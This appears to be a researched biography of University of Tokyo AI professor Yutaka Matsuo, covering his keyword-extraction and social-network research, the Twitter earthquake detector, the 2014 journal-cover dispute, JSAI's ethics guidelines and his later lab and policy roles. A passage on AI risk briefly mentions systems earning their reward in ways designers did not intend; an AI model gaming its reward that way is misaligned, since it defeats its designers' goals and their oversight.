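# Yutaka Matsuo's career: from the University of Tokyo to the chair of Japan's AI Strategy Council

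## Degrees, AIST and Stanford, 1993–2007

Yutaka Matsuo is a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, where he works on artificial intelligence and leads the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab. He chairs the AI Strategy Expert Panel, which advises the Japanese government on its national AI plan, and chaired its predecessor, the AI Strategy Council, from 2023 to 2025. Since 2017 he has also chaired the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), which promotes the industrial use of deep learning and certifies people's skills in it. He is an outside director of SoftBank Group and Panasonic Holdings, and in 2026 he joined the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

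The research in this section is mostly web mining, which means automatically extracting facts, relations or trends from web pages and social media. Matsuo later turned to deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Such networks learn useful features from data, whereas with older methods researchers had to choose them by hand. In *人工知能の活用と未来* ("The Use and Future of AI", 2021), Matsuo dates deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition to 2012, five years after the period covered here.

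His government posts are on councils of outside experts, which Japan's ministries and Cabinet Office set up to discuss policy in a given field. The government appoints the members. A chair can do much to shape a council's advice, but ministers and the Diet (the parliament) make the decisions.

### Tokyo, AIST and Stanford

Matsuo finished high school in Kagawa Prefecture in 1993 and took his first degree at the University of Tokyo in 1997, according to his own career summary in *技術者の役割・未来* (2025) ("The Role and Future of Engineers"). A bachelor's course in Japan normally takes four years, so he would have entered the university in 1993. The degree was in electronics and information engineering. A biography that the Nobel Prize organisation published for a 2025 event in Tokyo gives the subject as "Information and Communication Engineering", but both are English names for the same department,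 電子情報工学科.

Matsuo then took a master's degree at the same university. His summaries of his career don't give its date, but the usual two years would make it 1999. He completed his doctorate in engineering in March 2002 in Mitsuru Ishizuka's laboratory, according to his *人工知能の未来* (2015) ("The Future of AI"). His papers from that year, listed by his University of Tokyo laboratory, are a fair guide to his doctoral work. He and Ishizuka studied hypothetical reasoning, in which a program looks for the set of assumptions with the lowest total weight that would explain an observation. Finding the optimal set can take far too long, so they used linear and non-linear programming to find a nearly optimal one. He also worked on extracting keywords from documents, which won him his first prize.

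In April 2002 he became a researcher at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a large public research institute. From August 2005 he was a visiting researcher at Stanford University's Center for the Study of Language and Information, on a Japan Society for the Promotion of Science overseas fellowship that ran until 2007. He remained a full-time AIST researcher while visiting Stanford, according to a profile from the time, UMBC ebiquity's *Yutaka Matsuo*.

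*松尾 豊 Matsuo Yutaka*, in the national research grant database KAKEN, partly confirms this. It lists him at AIST from fiscal 2004 to fiscal 2006. It has no entry for 2002 or 2003 and does not mention Stanford, but KAKEN reconstructs past posts from grant records, so these gaps do not contradict his dates. The April 2002 start rests on Matsuo's own account. He led a project on extracting networks of researchers from the web in fiscal 2005 and gave up the lead in 2006 because he was abroad, which closely fits the Stanford years. KAKEN lists both Matsuo and Koiti Hasida of AIST as leaders of the project.

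### Keywords from a single document

A keyword extractor takes a document and returns the few terms that best indicate its subject. Word counts alone don't identify these terms, because many common words appear in documents on any subject. The usual method, tf-idf, multiplies a term's frequency in the document by a weight that shrinks as more documents in a collection contain the term. Matsuo and Ishizuka set out to extract keywords without such a collection. Their method won the 2002 paper award of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's main academic society for AI. An English version appeared at a conference in 2003, followed in 2004 by a journal article, *Keyword Extraction from a Single Document Using Word Co-occurrence Statistical Information*, which has 471 citations according to Crossref.

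The method relies on selectivity. A general word such as "large" turns up in the same sentences as any of the document's frequent terms, roughly in proportion to how common each of them is. A term that matters to the argument tends to turn up with a few of them and seldom with the rest. In outline, the program does the following:

1. It treats each sentence as a basket of terms, ignoring word order and grammar.
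2. It counts the terms and takes the most frequent, up to a limit of 30 per cent, as a reference set G.
3. It merges frequent terms with similar patterns of co-occurrence into clusters, so that near-synonyms do not split the count.
4. For every term w, it counts how often w shares a sentence with each member g of the reference set.
5. It compares those counts with what an unbiased term would show, scores the difference, and returns the terms with the highest scores.

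In its simplest form, without the clusters, the score is

$$\chi^2(w)=\sum_{g\in G}\frac{\left(\mathrm{freq}(w,g)-n_w\,p_g\right)^2}{n_w\,p_g}$$

where freq(w, g) is the number of times w and g share a sentence, n_w is the total of those counts for w over the whole reference set, and p_g is the share that g would take if w had no bias. This is the ordinary chi-squared statistic, which *The semantic mapping of words and co-words in contexts* (2010) likewise sums over the cells of a word matrix, comparing observed with expected values.

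In an invented example, a report on a river basin has three frequent terms, "river", "flood" and "dam", with expected shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The words "sediment" and "large" each co-occur with these terms a total of 20 times.

| | river | flood | dam | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 10 | 6 | 4 | |
| "sediment" | 4 | 2 | 14 | 31.3 |
| "large" | 11 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |

For "sediment" the sum is 36/10 + 16/6 + 100/4, or about 31.3. The two words have equal totals, so a plain count would rank them the same, but "sediment" has a much higher chi-squared score.

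Because the formula squares the differences, a shortfall raises the score just as an excess does. About 6 of the 31 points for "sediment" come from its rarity near "river" and "flood". Whether that is desirable depends on the task. *Algorithmic labeling in hierarchical classifications of publications* (2020) uses a single element of the same statistic to name groups of papers, but sets the score to zero whenever a term is no more frequent than expected.

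To test the method, Matsuo and Ishizuka asked authors to name at least five terms they thought indispensable to their own documents, then checked how many of these were among the 15 terms that each method returned. They reported that their method performed comparably to tf-idf while needing only the document itself. Co-occurrence may do better than tf-idf when a collection is available. The 2010 study *Keyword extraction using word co-occurrence* compared several measures on two sets of abstracts with manually assigned keywords, and found that co-occurrence information can improve on tf-idf in both precision and recall. The survey *Automatic keyphrase extraction and annotation* (2026) still includes chi-squared scoring and cites the same advantage, that it works on a single text, but cautions that statistical methods as a group have inherent limitations.

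### Social networks from search-engine counts

At AIST Matsuo applied co-occurrence to people, on the assumption that researchers whose names appear on the same web pages are probably related, just as words that appear in the same sentences are. *POLYPHONET* (Matsuo, Mori and Hamasaki, 2006) described a system that drew the social network of a research community from Google's hit counts. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman had already used this idea in the mid-1990s in a system called Referral Web, and Peter Mika's Flink did much the same for Semantic Web researchers. Matsuo and his colleagues added ways to distinguish types of relationship, reduce the number of searches, and link people with words.

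The system starts from a list of names, in this case people who had presented work at JSAI conferences. For each pair it runs three searches: one name, the other name, and both together. In the slides for the conference talk, Matsuo and colleagues used Matsuo himself as the example. His name alone had 500 hits. With Ishizuka (791 hits) he shared 124 pages, and with another AI researcher, Riichiro Mizoguchi (813 hits), only 11. POLYPHONET turns such counts into the strength of a tie with the overlap coefficient:

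$$f(X,Y)=\frac{n_{X\wedge Y}}{\min(n_X,\,n_Y)}\quad\text{if } n_X>30 \text{ and } n_Y>30,\ \text{otherwise } 0$$

On the slide's counts this gives 0.25 for Ishizuka and 0.02 for Mizoguchi. The program draws a link wherever the value passes a threshold.

Simply counting shared pages gives famous people too many links, because their names appear on so many pages. Dividing by the smaller of the two people's page counts corrects for this, and it suits a student whose name seldom appears without the supervisor's. But it can overrate the links of people who appear on few pages. Someone with three pages, two of which mention a well-known professor, would score 0.67. The minimum of 30 hits is meant to exclude such cases. Matsuo and colleagues checked the measure by testing whether pairs with higher values were more likely to have written a paper together. They were, but this was a fairly easy test,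 because co-authorship is also the kind of tie that the web documents best.

To identify the relation behind a link, the program fetches the top five pages for the pair of names and checks features such as whether the names share a line, or whether words like "laboratory" or "workshop" appear in the title. Matsuo and colleagues labelled more than 400 pages by hand and derived the classification rules from them using C4.5, a program that learns decision rules. They then tested the rules on another 200 pages. Precision is the share of the program's labels that were right, and recall is the share of true cases that it found.

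| Relation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Co-authors | 91.8% | 97.8% |
| Same laboratory | 70.9% | 86.9% |
| Same project | 74.4% | 91.8% |
| Same conference | 89.7% | 67.4% |

The rule for co-authors was simply that the two names appear in the same line. Laboratories were harder, presumably because their pages vary more. Matsuo and colleagues single out the laboratory class for low recall, but by their own figures the conference class had the lowest recall. People chose all of these features, a step that deep learning later made largely unnecessary.

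The other difficulty was the number of queries. The 503 participants of JSAI's 2003 conference form 126,253 pairs, and Google allowed 1,000 automated queries a day, so checking every pair would have taken about four months. But only about 2 per cent of the possible links existed. The program therefore read the top 20 pages for each person, noted which other participants appeared there, and ran the paired search only for those. This needed 19,182 queries, about 15 per cent as many, and still found at least 90 per cent of the ties with an overlap of 0.4. With the filter, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of people instead of its square, which let the team map a community of 7,000 researchers in disaster mitigation.

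The same counting works between a name and a word. For each researcher, the program collected candidate terms from ten pages and ranked them by how strongly they co-occurred with the name across the web. Its keywords reached a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.48 when judged against the answers of ten researchers, compared with 0.18 and 0.24 for tf-idf, which tended to return very rare words. The gap is wide, though the sample is small. The chi-squared statistic reappears here as a correction for words like "agent" that co-occur with nearly everyone in the field. Chi-squared weighting predicted which researchers would attend the same conference session better than two other weightings did, but all three did poorly.

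POLYPHONET was a working service as well as an experiment. Participants at three JSAI conferences and the 2005 International Conference on Ubiquitous Computing used it to look up researchers, find the shortest chain of acquaintances to someone, and plan which talks to attend. At each conference, between 217 and 308 of the roughly 500 to 640 participants used it. KAKEN's *2007 Fiscal Year Final Research Report Summary* presents the system as the outcome of the grant that Matsuo led before he went to Stanford.

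Hit counts can be wrong for several reasons. The most obvious is shared names, since a search for a common name counts pages about different people together. For the JSAI conferences, the team added each person's past and present affiliations to the query, which helps only if the pages mention them. For the conference on ubiquitous computing, they wrote a module that groups the pages found for a name and picks out phrases to distinguish one person from another.

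Web searches cannot find social ties that leave no trace on web pages. In *An Integrated Method for Social Network Extraction*, Hamasaki, Matsuo and colleagues tried to record such ties by letting conference participants declare whom they knew and register meetings by placing their smart cards on a reader together. Of 217 active users, 94 declared acquaintances and 162 registered a meeting. People were evidently more willing to use a card than to list their acquaintances, and both kinds of link depend on who takes part.

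A more basic objection to co-occurrence came up in a dispute about words. The psychologist Robert French had argued that certain questions would always expose a computer that had not lived a human life, and Peter Turney replied in 2001 that a program could answer them by counting co-occurrences over 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* reports that Turney's program failed even on simple questions of this kind, and attributes the failure to its inability to handle relations and context. The objection matters less for social networks, since Matsuo and colleagues needed co-occurrence only as a sign that a tie existed and then read the pages to classify it. But it does apply to the strength of a tie, because two people who appear together on 40 conference programmes may hardly know each other.

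The Information Processing Society of Japan gave Matsuo its 2007 Makoto Nagao Special Award for his research on extracting social networks from the web. In October 2007 he returned to the University of Tokyo as an associate professor.

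## Associate professor, journal editor and ethics chair, 2007–2018

The new post was in the Department of Technology Management for Innovation, part of the university's Graduate School of Engineering. The department teaches engineers how companies and governments turn technology into products, businesses and policy, so it is closer to business strategy than to computer science. In slides for a 2015 lecture, Matsuo also lists the university's centre for the "structuring of knowledge" as part of the appointment. He remained an associate professor until April 2019, and from 2014 his post was attached to an endowed chair.

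### Twitter users as earthquake sensors

After mining web pages that had accumulated over years, Matsuo turned to Twitter, where people posted within seconds of an event. In *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (2010), Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo treated each user as a sensor, but an unreliable one because the user might be asleep, busy or wrong. They chose earthquakes because Japan had many earthquakes and many Twitter users.

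Every three seconds their program searched for tweets containing the words "earthquake" or "shaking". Many results were useless, such as tweets about attending an earthquake conference or about yesterday's tremor. The team picked out live reports with a support vector machine, a standard method that learns from labelled examples to sort items into two classes. It could use the length of the tweet and the position of the search word, all the words in the tweet, and the words next to the search word. For the "earthquake" search, it did as well with length and position alone as with everything together. It found 87.5 per cent of the true reports, and 64 per cent of the tweets it accepted were genuine. Sakaki and colleagues suggest that startled people write very short tweets.

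About one accepted tweet in three was therefore wrong, and a single tweet could not justify an alarm. But several together could. If each accepted tweet has a 0.35 chance of being false, independently of the others, the probability that an earthquake has occurred after n tweets is

$$p=1-0.35^{\,n}$$

The system reported an earthquake once p passed 0.95. Two tweets give 0.88 and three give 0.96, so three are enough. The team also modelled how n grows. The rate of tweets after an event falls off roughly exponentially, so if n₀ arrive in the first interval, the expected total by time t is

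$$n(t)=n_0\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda(t+1)}}{1-e^{-\lambda}},\qquad \lambda=0.34$$

With two tweets in the first interval, the expected total one interval later is 3.4, which is enough for an alarm.

The formula relies heavily on the assumption that users report independently. If one user reports a tremor and ten followers repeat it, the formula counts eleven witnesses instead of one. The team therefore checked who posted after whom. News of a new Nintendo game spread quickly from user to user, but reports of earthquakes and typhoons hardly did, presumably because people had noticed the event for themselves. This check deals with copying, but a common cause, such as a television drama about an earthquake, could still prompt many false reports at once.

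To locate the earthquake, the program took the GPS position attached to a tweet or, failing that, the home location in the user's profile. It then applied a particle filter:

1. It scatters candidate points over a map of Japan.
2. It gives each point a weight, which is higher near the tweets and also takes account of where Twitter users live.
3. It draws a new set of points in proportion to those weights, so that they gather around the likelier places.
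4. It repeats this until the points settle, and returns their average position.

The particle filter's average error over 25 earthquakes was 3.01 degrees of latitude and longitude, compared with 3.62 for a weighted average of the tweets' positions and 3.85 for a Kalman filter, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Three degrees is roughly 300 km, so the estimates could indicate a region of Japan but not much more. Earthquakes under the sea or in thinly populated areas were the hardest to locate.

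Detection worked much better. The Japan Meteorological Agency grades how strongly the ground shakes at a given place, and most people indoors feel a tremor of intensity 3. The results below cover two months from August 2009.

| Intensity | Earthquakes | Detected | Detected promptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 78 | 70 (89.7%) | 53 (67.9%) |
| 3 or more | 25 | 24 (96.0%) | 20 (80.0%) |
| 4 or more | 3 | 3 (100%) | 3 (100%) |

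Sakaki and colleagues do not report how often the system raised false alarms, so its detection rates are hard to judge.

From August 2009 the team ran the system as a public service, Toretter, which e-mailed registered users. For the ten earthquakes whose times they list, the e-mail went out 19 to 95 seconds after the event, typically after about 30. The agency's broadcast announcements took six minutes on average, but since 2007 it had also run a faster early warning service, whose instruments detect the first, weaker waves and trigger an alert before the damaging ones arrive. The paper describes this service but does not compare its speed with Toretter's. A seismic wave travels about 90 to 210 km in 30 seconds, so Toretter could only forewarn people at least that far from the earthquake.

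The model also assumes that only one event is happening at a time, which is reasonable for earthquakes but not for traffic jams. In a later chapter, *Earthquake Observation by Social Sensors*, Sakaki and Matsuo stress cost instead of speed, noting that a network of accurate physical sensors over a wide area is expensive. The 2010 paper received the Test of Time Award in 2022 from the ACM Web Conference, the successor to the conference where it appeared.

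### The journal and its cover

Matsuo had joined the editorial board of JSAI's journal in June 2004, while still at AIST. He became deputy editor-in-chief in 2010, and from June 2012 to June 2014 he was editor-in-chief and sat on the society's board of directors. He then chaired the society's ethics committee until June 2018, and was a director again from 2020 to 2022. In a 2015 profile, Matsuo describes himself as the journal's youngest editor-in-chief up to then. In his 2015 book, according to a text on the language-learning site LingQ, he recalls that he first declined the deputy's post because he thought he was too young. Once in charge, he decided to act aggressively and change whatever needed fundamental repair.

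One of his targets was the journal's title, which changed from *Journal of JSAI* to *Artificial Intelligence* with the January 2014 issue. In *Announcement on name change and new cover design*, Matsuo and Kurihara (2014) explained that most people had no interest in the society but were curious about the technology. They also thought that researchers might have handled the AI boom of the 1980s badly, and wanted to do better this time.

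They held an open competition for the new cover and received about 100 designs in four weeks. The winning design ranked first with both the editorial committee and the general public, and second with the directors. It showed a young woman holding a broom, with a cable plugged into her back, representing a vacuum cleaner that had become intelligent. Matsuo and Kurihara admitted to some worry about whether it suited a learned journal and what past presidents would think, but did not mention how it portrayed women.

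Critics objected to this. According to *Illustrated cover of robotics journal accused of discriminating against women*, the artist Sputniko!, then at the MIT Media Lab, called the image "too horrible" and thought that showing a female robot doing housework on the cover of an academic journal was insensitive. The image was worse because women still did most of the housework in Japan, as AFP's *Japan academics sorry for 'robot' cleaning woman cover* (2014) pointed out.

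The chief editor and his deputy replied in a statement on 9 January. They denied any intention to discriminate, but accepted that the design left "room for the interpretation that women should clean" and regretted not considering the matter more carefully. They also noted that AI has no physical form and is hard to draw.

The journal then gave the critics space in its March issue, which carried a special feature on the dispute. In that feature, Ikeda and Yamasaki (2014) examined the dispute from the standpoint of visual representation studies in *Analyses on Opinions and Arguments of the Cover Design*. A year after the first cover, Osawa (2015) presented a new design and summarized the arguments in *Announcement about the Renewal of the Cover Design of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Matsuo concedes in his book that the choice of the first cover had lacked some thought, but adds that, for better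 or worse, the row introduced many people to the term "artificial intelligence".

### The 2015 book and the risk from AI

Kadokawa published the book, 人工知能は人間を超えるか ("Does Artificial Intelligence Surpass Humans?"), in 2015. It won several prizes, including the Okawa Publishing Award. According to a 2016 review in the Osaka periodical 産業能率, the book is for readers with no background in AI and aims to correct the public's skewed ideas and excessive expectations of the subject.

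Matsuo (2016) made the case for deep learning in the English slides *Will AI surpass human intelligence?*. He argued that several famous difficulties of AI were the same problem. In each, a human had to observe the world and build the model, and the computer automated only what came afterwards. People had to choose features, the properties of the data that a program uses, by hand. In robot planning, they had to describe the world in advance, and the exceptions never ended (the "frame problem"). A computer with the words "horse" and "stripes" could not work out what a zebra was, because it had never connected the words to anything (the "symbol grounding problem").

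Matsuo considered deep learning a breakthrough because it removed that human step. His main evidence came from a yearly image recognition contest. In 2012 a deep network had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, while the best conventional entry had 26.6 per cent. By March 2015 Google had reached 4.8 per cent, slightly below the human error rate of 5.1 per cent, although that human figure came from one person, the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Matsuo also pointed to a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games by trial and error and beat the best human score in more than half of them.

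Matsuo called such systems "child AI" because they were learning to recognise things, then act, then speak, as small children do. "Adult AI" handled expert tasks but relied on features people had designed. He expected child AI to suit Japanese manufacturing, farming and construction, where materials varied and workers were scarce. He predicted that robots would do housework and nursing care before AI achieved real language understanding, which he placed around 2025. The date was a fair guess, but the order was wrong, because language models learned to translate and converse, largely from text, well before robots could do housework.

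Matsuo was reassuring about the danger of AI. In NIRA's *The Near Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a collection of interviews from a Japanese think tank, he called AI a subsystem of society that carries out goals people have set. He said it would remain a tool and would not enslave anyone. He found it hard to imagine one AI creating another and starting a runaway process, even if AI exceeded the human brain. A June 2015 column, reposted by Scaruffi (2015) as *Humans may face a singular concern when it comes to robot employment*, reports that he told the magazine *Aera* that life and intelligence are different things.

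Matsuo and the eight other members of the ethics committee explained the reasoning in an article published in September 2016. They reported that nobody had a workable method for building an AI that rewrites and improves itself, and that the experts on the committee mostly rejected the idea that AI itself posed a risk. They cited Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, for the view that people confuse intelligence with traits that evolution gave to humans, such as the wish to survive or dominate, which a machine need not have.

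This is a good reply to the film version of the danger, in which a machine comes to hate its makers, but a weaker one to the worry that a machine might do harm while pursuing the goal it was given, since that requires no will to live. The committee partly recognized this. They discussed work by Google researchers on badly specified goals, including systems that earn their reward in ways the designer did not want, and were convinced that such accidents could happen. They also granted that experts had misjudged technologies before. The article is therefore more cautious than Matsuo's 2015 remarks, though it does not abandon them. He is not known to have withdrawn the 2015 argument since, and from 2023 his government posts required him to take up AI risk again as a matter of policy.

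The committee considered human misuse of AI the more immediate danger. Besides weapons, its members worried about chatbots that could persuade people to buy things, commit crimes or fall in love, and they mentioned Chinese men who had become attached to one called Xiaoice.

### The ethical guidelines

The committee had existed since 2014 and included a science fiction writer, a science journalist and a business consultant as well as academics. Its members had trouble agreeing even on what AI was. Matsuo said in 2016 that they also feared someone outside the field would issue a hasty set of "laws of AI" for political or marketing purposes. They decided to start with a code of conduct for researchers.

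The draft that Matsuo's committee published on 6 June 2016 was meant for all AI researchers and developers, and its ten headings all concerned human conduct. The committee revised it after public comments and advice from ethicists, and JSAI's board approved it in 2017 as *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*. This version covers only the society's members. The committee removed a heading on "enlightening" society, and members are now to learn from society as well as inform it. Other clauses require them to keep AI safe and controllable, warn the public of dangers they discover, and protect people who report misuse.

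The revision also added a ninth clause, addressed to AI. The English version requires AI to follow the same policies as members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". The Japanese text from Matsuo's committee states more clearly that AI must be *able* to comply before it can become a member of society. Neither version requires anything of an AI that is only a tool.

Matsuo (2017) compared the clause to Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and thought that Japanese people, raised on the cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon, could easily imagine AI as a member of society. He presented the clause as a way to start a discussion while the EU was debating legal personhood for robots. The guidelines had no enforcement mechanism, and the society had no immediate plan to check papers or projects against them.

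Oddly, the clause implies that an AI following the guidelines as members do would share their responsibility for keeping AI, including itself, under control. The guidelines leave open whether this would make the AI safer or merely give it a say in its own supervision.

Matsuo quotes Shun Tutiya, a professor who praised the society for making clear that its researchers were not "mad scientists". But Tutiya was commenting on the draft in June 2016, before the clause on AI existed. According to JSAI's record of a public meeting in May 2017, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo called the clause unique. Ema sat on the committee, so her assessment was not independent. She classed the guidelines mostly as research ethics, but this clause as "ethical AI", meaning AI that itself behaves morally. She noted that two documents from abroad, the Asilomar principles and a long report from the engineering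 body IEEE, addressed lawyers and funders as well as engineers. Both also discussed autonomous weapons, which the Japanese guidelines do not name.

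## Laboratory, deep learning association and company boards, 2014–2026

In April 2014, two months before he took over JSAI's ethics committee, Matsuo became a project associate professor in the same department. A project post (特任) at a Japanese university has a fixed term and is paid from a specific grant or donation rather than the regular budget. Matsuo's post belonged to an endowed chair called Global Consumer Intelligence (GCI), which he co-chaired. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and a group of companies supported its data science course, which the laboratory still offers.

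Matsuo's *Profile* also lists a visiting associate professorship at the National University of Singapore from 2014 to 2018. From 2015 to 2018 he directed the planning team at the Artificial Intelligence Research Center of AIST, his first employer. He became a full professor in April 2019 and headed his department from 2023 to 2025, the same years he chaired the AI Strategy Council.

### Research and courses

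Matsuo divides his laboratory's work into basic research, courses, joint projects with companies, and help for startups. The research covers robotics, language models, the brain, and world models, which are networks that learn to predict what will happen next, including the results of their own actions. A robot with a good world model can try out several movements inside the model and carry out only the most promising.

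World models build on deep generative models, which learn to produce data like the data they have seen. Masahiro Suzuki and Matsuo won the Information Processing Society of Japan's 2018 paper award for one that works in both directions between two kinds of data, such as an image x and a description w. It treats both as products of one hidden summary z:

$$p(x,w)=\int p(x\mid z)\,p(w\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

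The model draws a picture from a description by finding values of z that fit the words and generating an image from those values. It can also go from picture to words through the same z. A similar problem arises in robotics, where cameras and touch sensors give different kinds of data about the same situation.

Matsuo's department still called the group the Matsuo Lab in its leaflet for 2020. By November 2021, Matsuo and Yusuke Iwasawa were presenting it to prospective students as the Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab. Neither leaflet explains the change, but Iwasawa had been promoted from project assistant professor to project lecturer in between, so the new name probably recognised his part in leading the group. The lab had 19 doctoral, 11 master's and 4 undergraduate students at the time.

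The courses reach far more people. The laboratory has taught deep learning since 2015, and Matsuo now puts attendance at about 10,000 students and working people a year. More than 10,000 students have attended the GCI course since it began. The total in both leaflets was just over 3,000 for all the courses, so most of the growth seems to have come after 2021. Anyone from junior high school to graduate school can apply, and in 2024 the laboratory extended the deadline for students, citing demand (松尾・岩澤研究室, *GCI 2024 Winter 学生のみ募集再延長*, 2024). Attendance figures do not show how many people finish, which matters for a course open to beginners.

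The laboratory's language model course draws on its experience of building Weblab-10B, which it released in August 2023. The model has ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) and handles Japanese and English. Another model, Tanuki, followed in August 2024. Volunteers, including people who had taken the course, built it with government-subsidised computing time. They first trained a model of eight billion parameters, then copied parts of it eight times to make a "mixture of experts", in which a small routing network picks two of the eight copies for each piece of text. The result had about 47 billion parameters but used only about 13 billion at a time. Both models are now far behind the leading ones, and their more lasting value was probably that a few hundred people in Japan learned how to train a language model.

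### A Silicon Valley in Hongo

Matsuo wants to build the equivalent of Silicon Valley around Hongo, the university's main campus in central Tokyo. He had seen Silicon Valley during his two years at Stanford. His plan is a loop in which courses find and train students, company projects give them real data to work on, and some of them start businesses. Part of the wealth these businesses create then pays for more research. The last step is the least certain, because a successful startup has no duty to support the laboratory it came from.

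PKSHA Technology is the best example so far. Katsuya Uenoyama, who took his doctorate in the laboratory, co-founded the company in 2012, and it listed on the Tokyo stock market in 2017. From its head office in Hongo, it sells businesses AI products such as help desks and chat agents. In 2018 the education ministry gave PKSHA its award for university ventures and recognised Matsuo as the company's supporter at the university. PKSHA has since returned to the laboratory as a research partner, roughly as the loop requires. But it started two years before the GCI course, so it was more a model for Matsuo's programme than a product of it.

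The laboratory also supported the launch of Gunosy, a news app company. Matsuo now aims for 100 university startups a year, but two early successes don't show that a laboratory can produce companies at that rate. To find more founders, the laboratory runs a practical course in starting data-driven businesses. Matsuo also chairs the committee of DCON, a deep learning contest for students at Japan's technical colleges.

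University laboratories are not well suited to building software for clients, since students graduate and researchers need to publish. The Matsuo Institute, 松尾研究所 in Japanese, does this work as a separate company. In a 2026 leaflet it reports more than 20 projects under way and says that over 90 per cent of its projects continue. Its past work includes:

- an excavator that digs by itself, for the construction company Fujita
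- school software, for the education company Sprix, that predicts when a pupil is about to forget a word and sets homework just before
- a system that warns care home staff of falls
- a trial of language models for searching and organising data, for an unnamed central government ministry

The institute applies methods from university research and is supposed to return new research questions and experienced people to the university. It also takes student interns. Matsuo has been its technical adviser since 2020, according to his profile on the laboratory's website. The two organisations are legally separate but closely tied. He lists joint research with companies as one of the laboratory's four activities and says the institute carries it out.

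### The Japan AI Index

In June 2026 the laboratory announced a project with PKSHA and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to measure how AI is changing work in Japan. In PKSHA Technology's *Matsuo Lab (UTokyo), PKSHA, and Anthropic Partner*, Matsuo argued that Japan lacked data on what AI was changing and that people were debating it on intuition. The laboratory leads the analysis, Anthropic supplies anonymised statistics on how people use Claude, and PKSHA contributes its experience of putting AI into companies. They plan to compare the Claude figures with official data on jobs, wages and productivity, and to release a first report around the autumn of fiscal 2026.

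The preliminary figures, from February 2026, measure Claude use relative to the working-age population. A prefecture with 10 per cent of Japan's working-age people and 20 per cent of its Claude use would have a rate twice the national average. Use is concentrated in Tokyo, Osaka and Kanagawa. Even in computing and mathematics, the occupations that have adopted AI most, the Japanese rate is only 40 per cent of the American one.

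In October 2026 the AI Strategy Expert Panel, which Matsuo chairs, received a comparison that the economy ministry had made from the laboratory's material. Japan was above the world average in computing and office work but below it in transport, food service, and architecture and engineering, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). This is compatible with the 40 per cent figure, since the United States is well above the world average. According to the paper, the measure does not directly show how widely people have adopted AI in general or how it affects productivity.

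That warning matters because someone who uses only ChatGPT does not appear in the data. A separate survey of 96,156 workers, which the panel saw at the same meeting, gives some support to the overall pattern. It found that 46.8 per cent of workers in information and communications had generative AI at their workplace, at least on trial, against 12.4 per cent in logistics and transport and 8.9 per cent in health and care. The survey did not depend on Claude, so the gap between desk work and front-line work is probably real. The partners call the laboratory's role neutral, but the other two partners sell AI and would gain from wider adoption. Outsiders will be able to judge the index better if the laboratory publishes its methods in enough detail to repeat the analysis.

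The same year, the Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory supervised the Japanese translation of the preliminary report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Matsuo had joined in February.

### The Japan Deep Learning Association

Matsuo has chaired the JDLA since its founding in June 2017 and also chairs its examination committee. Okada (2024) describes it in *AI時代に求められる人材育成* as an industry body that aims to make Japanese industry more competitive through deep learning. Ryutaro Okada, the association's executive director, had earlier co-founded the AI company ABEJA. The members are mainly companies whose business centres on deep learning, along with individual experts. The association trains people and makes policy proposals to public bodies.

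The JDLA offers two certificates to individuals. The general one (G検定) is for people who need to understand deep learning and use it in business, and is open to anyone. The test has about 145 multiple-choice questions and costs 13,200 yen, or 5,500 yen for students. The results for the five rounds from January to September 2026 come from *G検定 2027年1月の試験日と申込み期間（1/8まで）・合格率* (2026) on oaoage, an exam information site that quotes the JDLA's announcements.

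| Round in 2026 | Candidates | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8,529 | 6,718 | 78.8% |
| March | 12,027 | 9,265 | 77.0% |
| May | 8,305 | 6,843 | 82.4% |
| July | 9,241 | 7,677 | 83.1% |
| September | 14,908 | 11,475 | 77.0% |

In total, 41,978 of 53,010 candidates passed, or 79 per cent. In the first test, in 2017, 823 of about 1,500 candidates passed, or 55 per cent, according to slides for the Cabinet Office (JDLA, 2018). Candidates may have become better prepared, since they now have an official textbook and sample questions. The test may also have become easier, but outsiders can't easily tell because the JDLA does not publish the pass mark.

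Candidates can sit the test online or at a test centre. In September 80 per cent of online candidates passed, compared with 63 per cent at the centres, and the gap was about as wide in March and May. Online candidates did better even though they get 100 minutes and the others get 120 for about the same number of questions. People who choose the online test may know more, but some may also be looking up answers, which an employer can't tell from the certificate alone.

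The engineer certificate (E資格) is for people who build deep learning systems. It costs 33,000 yen, and candidates must have completed a course accredited by the JDLA within the previous two years. In February 2026, 1,317 people took the test and 911 passed, or 69 per cent, according to oaoage's *E資格 2027年2月の試験日と申込み期間（12/1〜）・合格率* (2026). One sample question that JDLA (2018) published concerns gradient descent, the usual way of training a network. The candidate sees a short program with a line missing and has to choose the one that carries out the update

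$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, L for its error and η for the size of each step. The minus sign moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error.

Someone could answer this correctly without having trained a working network. The association recognised this problem early, explaining that a short exam alone could hardly measure an engineer's ability because training a network takes a long time and involves chance (JDLA, 2018). It therefore requires engineer candidates to take accredited courses, which include many programming exercises in Python. This makes the engineer certificate better evidence of practical skill, but also more expensive, since the providers charge separately for their courses. The general certificate shows only that someone has learned the subject's concepts and vocabulary. In a JDLA survey of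 881 candidates, the most commonly reported study time was 30 to 50 hours.

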